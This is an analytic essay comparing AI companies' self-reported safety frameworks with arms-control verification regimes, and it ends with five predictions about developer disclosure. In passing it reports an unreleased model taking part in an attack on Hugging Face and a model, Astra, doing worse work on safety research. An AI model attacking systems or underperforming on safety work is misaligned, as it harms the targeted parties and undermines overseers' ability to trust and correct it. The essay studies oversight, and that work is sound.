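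The objections also apply less to biology than to nuclear weapons because microbes, like AI, have many peaceful uses and no scarce ingredient. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to argue that the mix of peaceful and military uses made biological inspections politically harder. The BWC is probably the best place to start looking for a precedent for AI.

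Measurement is a more serious difficulty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty distinguished two types of missile by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Any trained expert could check the reading. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no test for dangerous behaviour that would convince the whole field.

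Some supporters of verification answer that inspectors could measure the hardware instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Baker's argument that checking AI might become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips. The number of sites need not be an obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and adds that intelligence agencies probably know where the large data centres are. But most of what a safety framework promises concerns things like whether a company's filters work and whether it reports failed tests, and records of chip use would show only how much computing the company did.

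Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic". People can learn how to think about monitoring from past treaties, but some depended on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A country that expects to win a permanent lead in AI has no such reason to hold back. Daley also describes a trap in which closer monitoring exposes more secrets, so the monitored side restricts it, which leaves doubts about compliance and leads to demands for still closer monitoring. Something similar happened on a small scale with METR's redacted report on Anthropic.

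Engineers also cannot settle how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate.

Some writers find the comparison useful. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) treats the Soviet biological weapons programme as a warning against relying too heavily on self-reporting. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, Sofi (2026) discusses the specialists Anthropic and OpenAI have sought to hire to study chemical and biological risks. Sofi argues that these specialists do the work of international verification officers but answer only to their company, which can overrule or dismiss them. The OPCW has the relevant expertise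 but cannot require a developer to show it anything.

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, take a middle position. They accept that AI fits poorly with treaties that define, limit and monitor a capability, but they want developers, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraint before the technology spreads. More than 100 people met in California in April 2026 to begin that work.

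*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, because a company's statement about itself means little unless a trusted third party verifies it. That rating partly follows from the paper's definition of self-regulation as having no independent certifier.

The comparison therefore explains fairly well why self-reports go wrong, but it is much less useful for planning what AI inspectors should do.

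### How developers differ from states

Some of the differences should make developers easier to check. There are only about two dozen companies to watch, so a small team can read every framework, as SaferAI's did. Anyone with an account can test a released model, while the public has no such access to another country's biodefence laboratory. Public testing helps less with models that companies use only internally, and an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

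Employees at AI companies can also speak more freely than Soviet scientists could. Pasechnik had to defect to speak out, while an engineer in San Francisco can resign and talk to a newspaper. The engineer still risks their career and perhaps a lawsuit, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have made that risk look larger.

Courts and regulators also have power over companies. California has already subpoenaed and sued OpenAI, and the state's AI safety law forbids misleading statements about compliance, according to Fortune (2026). Nobody had comparable power over the Soviet government. The California law's main weakness is that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

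Other differences make developers less likely than states to restrain themselves, and the largest is financial. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and hard to control, so states gave up little by renouncing them. A developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. The survival of the ban on biological weapons is therefore no reason to expect AI companies to restrain themselves.

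Developers also write their own rules and can change them at will, whereas a BWC member needs the others' agreement to change a form.

Finally, there is no agreed way to measure the risks. Every company that Stelling and colleagues scored got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning. Tests also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes it half the time. On the paper's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models could handle tasks twice as long by the time METR published its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models.

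The advantages help outsiders find out that something went wrong, but the disadvantages make it harder to establish that it broke a rule. If both effects are real, the AI industry should have many public incidents and few undisputed breaches, which is roughly what has happened so far.

### How much a small sample can support

The eight regimes are a small, non-random sample. The BWC cases are well known because the declarations failed. A self-assessment regime that worked would attract fewer defectors, journalists and researchers, so this sample probably makes self-assessment look worse than it is.

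American nuclear power is a partial counterexample. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls it an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation. The industry's institute inspects plants, and its findings help set the premiums that their mutual insurer charges. The institute once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. The industry's success depended on inspections, financial incentives and a regulator, so it doesn't show that unchecked reports are reliable. A better counterexample would be a regime whose reports went unchecked but later proved accurate.

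Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies the same six questions to six arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Oversight looked weaker where the AI systems were more capable, but Rost could not tell whether capability was the reason, because those arrangements may also have been worse designed. Similarly, states may accept arms inspectors mainly for weapons they don't much want, in which case inspected regimes would look better even if inspection achieved nothing.

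### Five predictions

The record of these regimes suggests five predictions about AI developers. Most of the AI evidence was already public by December 2026, so a prediction that fits it deserves only modest credit, and later events will be a fairer test.

| Prediction | AI record so far | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication will spread faster than substance | Not yet testable | The median SaferAI score of the same 12 companies doubles to 36% before the number of frameworks doubles to 24 |
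| Omissions will cluster where the facts are most sensitive | Supported, with exceptions | Outsiders with full access find omissions just as common on routine subjects |
| Reports will go unexamined unless some body has the job | Contradicted for the leading developers | Readers without a mandate regularly examine the reports |
| Companies will read undefined terms in their own favour | Supported, with exceptions | On a list of terms fixed beforehand, companies choose the stricter reading at least half the time |
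| Serious errors will surface through insiders and outside testers | Mixed | Most serious errors that become public by the end of 2028 appear first in companies' own reports |

**Publication and substance.** Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but only an expert can judge how good it is, so pressure on companies mostly leads them to publish frameworks rather than improve them. The new laws have a similar effect because they require a framework but set little of its content. Fines for breaking a framework also give companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

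More companies now publish safety frameworks, but a single round of scores can't show whether their substance is improving more slowly. The test should follow the same 12 companies, since weak newcomers could lower the median score even if all the others improved.

A company often has a respectable reason, such as security or competition, to withhold the facts that would harm it most. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell a justified omission from a self-serving one.

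The best numbers come from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper divides eight promises that 16 companies had made to the US government into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and gives a point only where the company had published evidence of keeping its word. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft it was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero doesn't mean that the weights were unprotected, since some of the 11 hardly build models of their own and companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defences. Still, companies published the least evidence on one of the most sensitive subjects, and the redactions from METR's November assessment fit the same pattern.

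There are exceptions. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of the company's classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. The gap concerned known types of chemical and biological weapon, which are among the most sensitive subjects. A proper test would have to list the sensitive subjects in advance, because otherwise anyone could call a fact sensitive just because a company left it out.

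Technical reports may go unread because reading them takes scarce expertise and the benefit goes to everyone, so each possible reader has a reason to leave it to somebody else. This describes the BWC well, but outsiders do read what the leading AI developers publish. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages, and the blogger's commentary appeared the next day. Wang and colleagues also scored the White House commitments, even though these came with no monitoring body.

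AI companies' reports are few and, unlike most BWC forms, public. Readers could still fail to keep up with them. If 12 companies each published 186 pages twice a year, a conscientious reader would have to read nearly 4,500 pages each year.

A narrower version of the prediction still holds. Volunteers read the reports, but they can seldom check the facts behind them. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published. METR could reveal how close Anthropic's estimate was to its threshold only because it had access to the private report. The closest that outsiders using public information have come to catching a factual problem is the Midas Project's inference about Google's Deep Think, which Google has not confirmed.

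When a safety framework leaves terms undefined, the company is the first to interpret them. It bears the burden of any strict reading, and usually nobody above it can overrule a lenient one. OpenAI read its framework leniently for GPT-5.3-Codex, as xAI did for its coding model and South African officials did with the word "offensive".

Companies sometimes read their own rules strictly. OpenAI treated the same Codex model as High risk for hacking without definitive evidence that it was, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met based on models it had not yet built. Lenient readings also get more publicity, because critics have no reason to complain about strict ones.

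To avoid that bias, critics could list ten ambiguous terms now and record how companies interpret each one when it first matters. If a coin toss decided each interpretation, nine or ten would favour companies only about 1% of the time (11 ÷ 1,024), so that result would be hard to attribute to chance.

**How errors surface.** A company can't report errors it hasn't noticed, and it has reasons not to report many of the ones it has noticed. Defectors revealed the Soviet programme. In AI, Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, and METR found the weak survey evidence in Anthropic's February report.

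But developers have volunteered more than one would expect from the arms control record. OpenAI disclosed that Astra did worse work on safety research, which no outsider had discovered. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after finding alarming facts that Anthropic "did not have to disclose". The classifier gap matters most here because it was the company's own failure, not just a model's bad behaviour.

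The prediction also leaves out victims and courts, which have exposed at least as much in AI as employees have. Hugging Face was a victim, and California's allegation of many more incidents at OpenAI came out in a lawsuit. Any count will still miss the errors that nobody reveals. If developers' own reports become the first source for most known errors, developers may have become more candid, or outsiders may have lost the access they needed to find the rest.
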